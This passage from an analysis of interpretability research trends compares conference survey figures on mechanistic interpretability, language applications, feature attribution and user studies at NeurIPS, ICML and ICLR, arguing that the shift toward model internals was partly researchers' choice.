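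The conference survey offers a partial check, since it gives separate figures for consecutive years at the same conferences.

| Share of interpretability papers | NeurIPS 2023 → 2024 | ICML 2023 → 2024 | ICLR 2024 → 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly mechanistic interpretability | 18% → 23% | 8% → 17% | 20% → 30% |
| Applied to language tasks | 23% → 23% | 11% → 32% | 32% → 34% |
| Mainly feature attribution | 18% → 11% | 24% → 25% | 15% → 15% |
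| User study | 11% → 11% | 11% → 9% | 11% → 11% |

At NeurIPS and ICLR, mechanistic work grew while the share of papers with applications to language hardly changed. This suggests that some of the shift toward studying model internals was a choice by interpretability researchers, not just a response to changes in the models. ICML is less informative because its 2023 figures appear to come from only 38 papers, so 8 percent is just three papers.

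The conference papers had also shifted less toward language than the workshop papers. Averaged over the six meetings, 46 percent had applications to images and 26 percent to language. Sixteen percent were mainly about models other than neural networks, and such models hardly appear in the 2025 workshop titles.

User studies were already scarce when the papers were about rule lists and image classifiers, so language models did not cause the scarcity. The share of conference papers with user studies stayed near one in ten as the subject changed. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest that machine-learning researchers avoid such studies because they cost more and take longer, a reason that applies to any kind of model.
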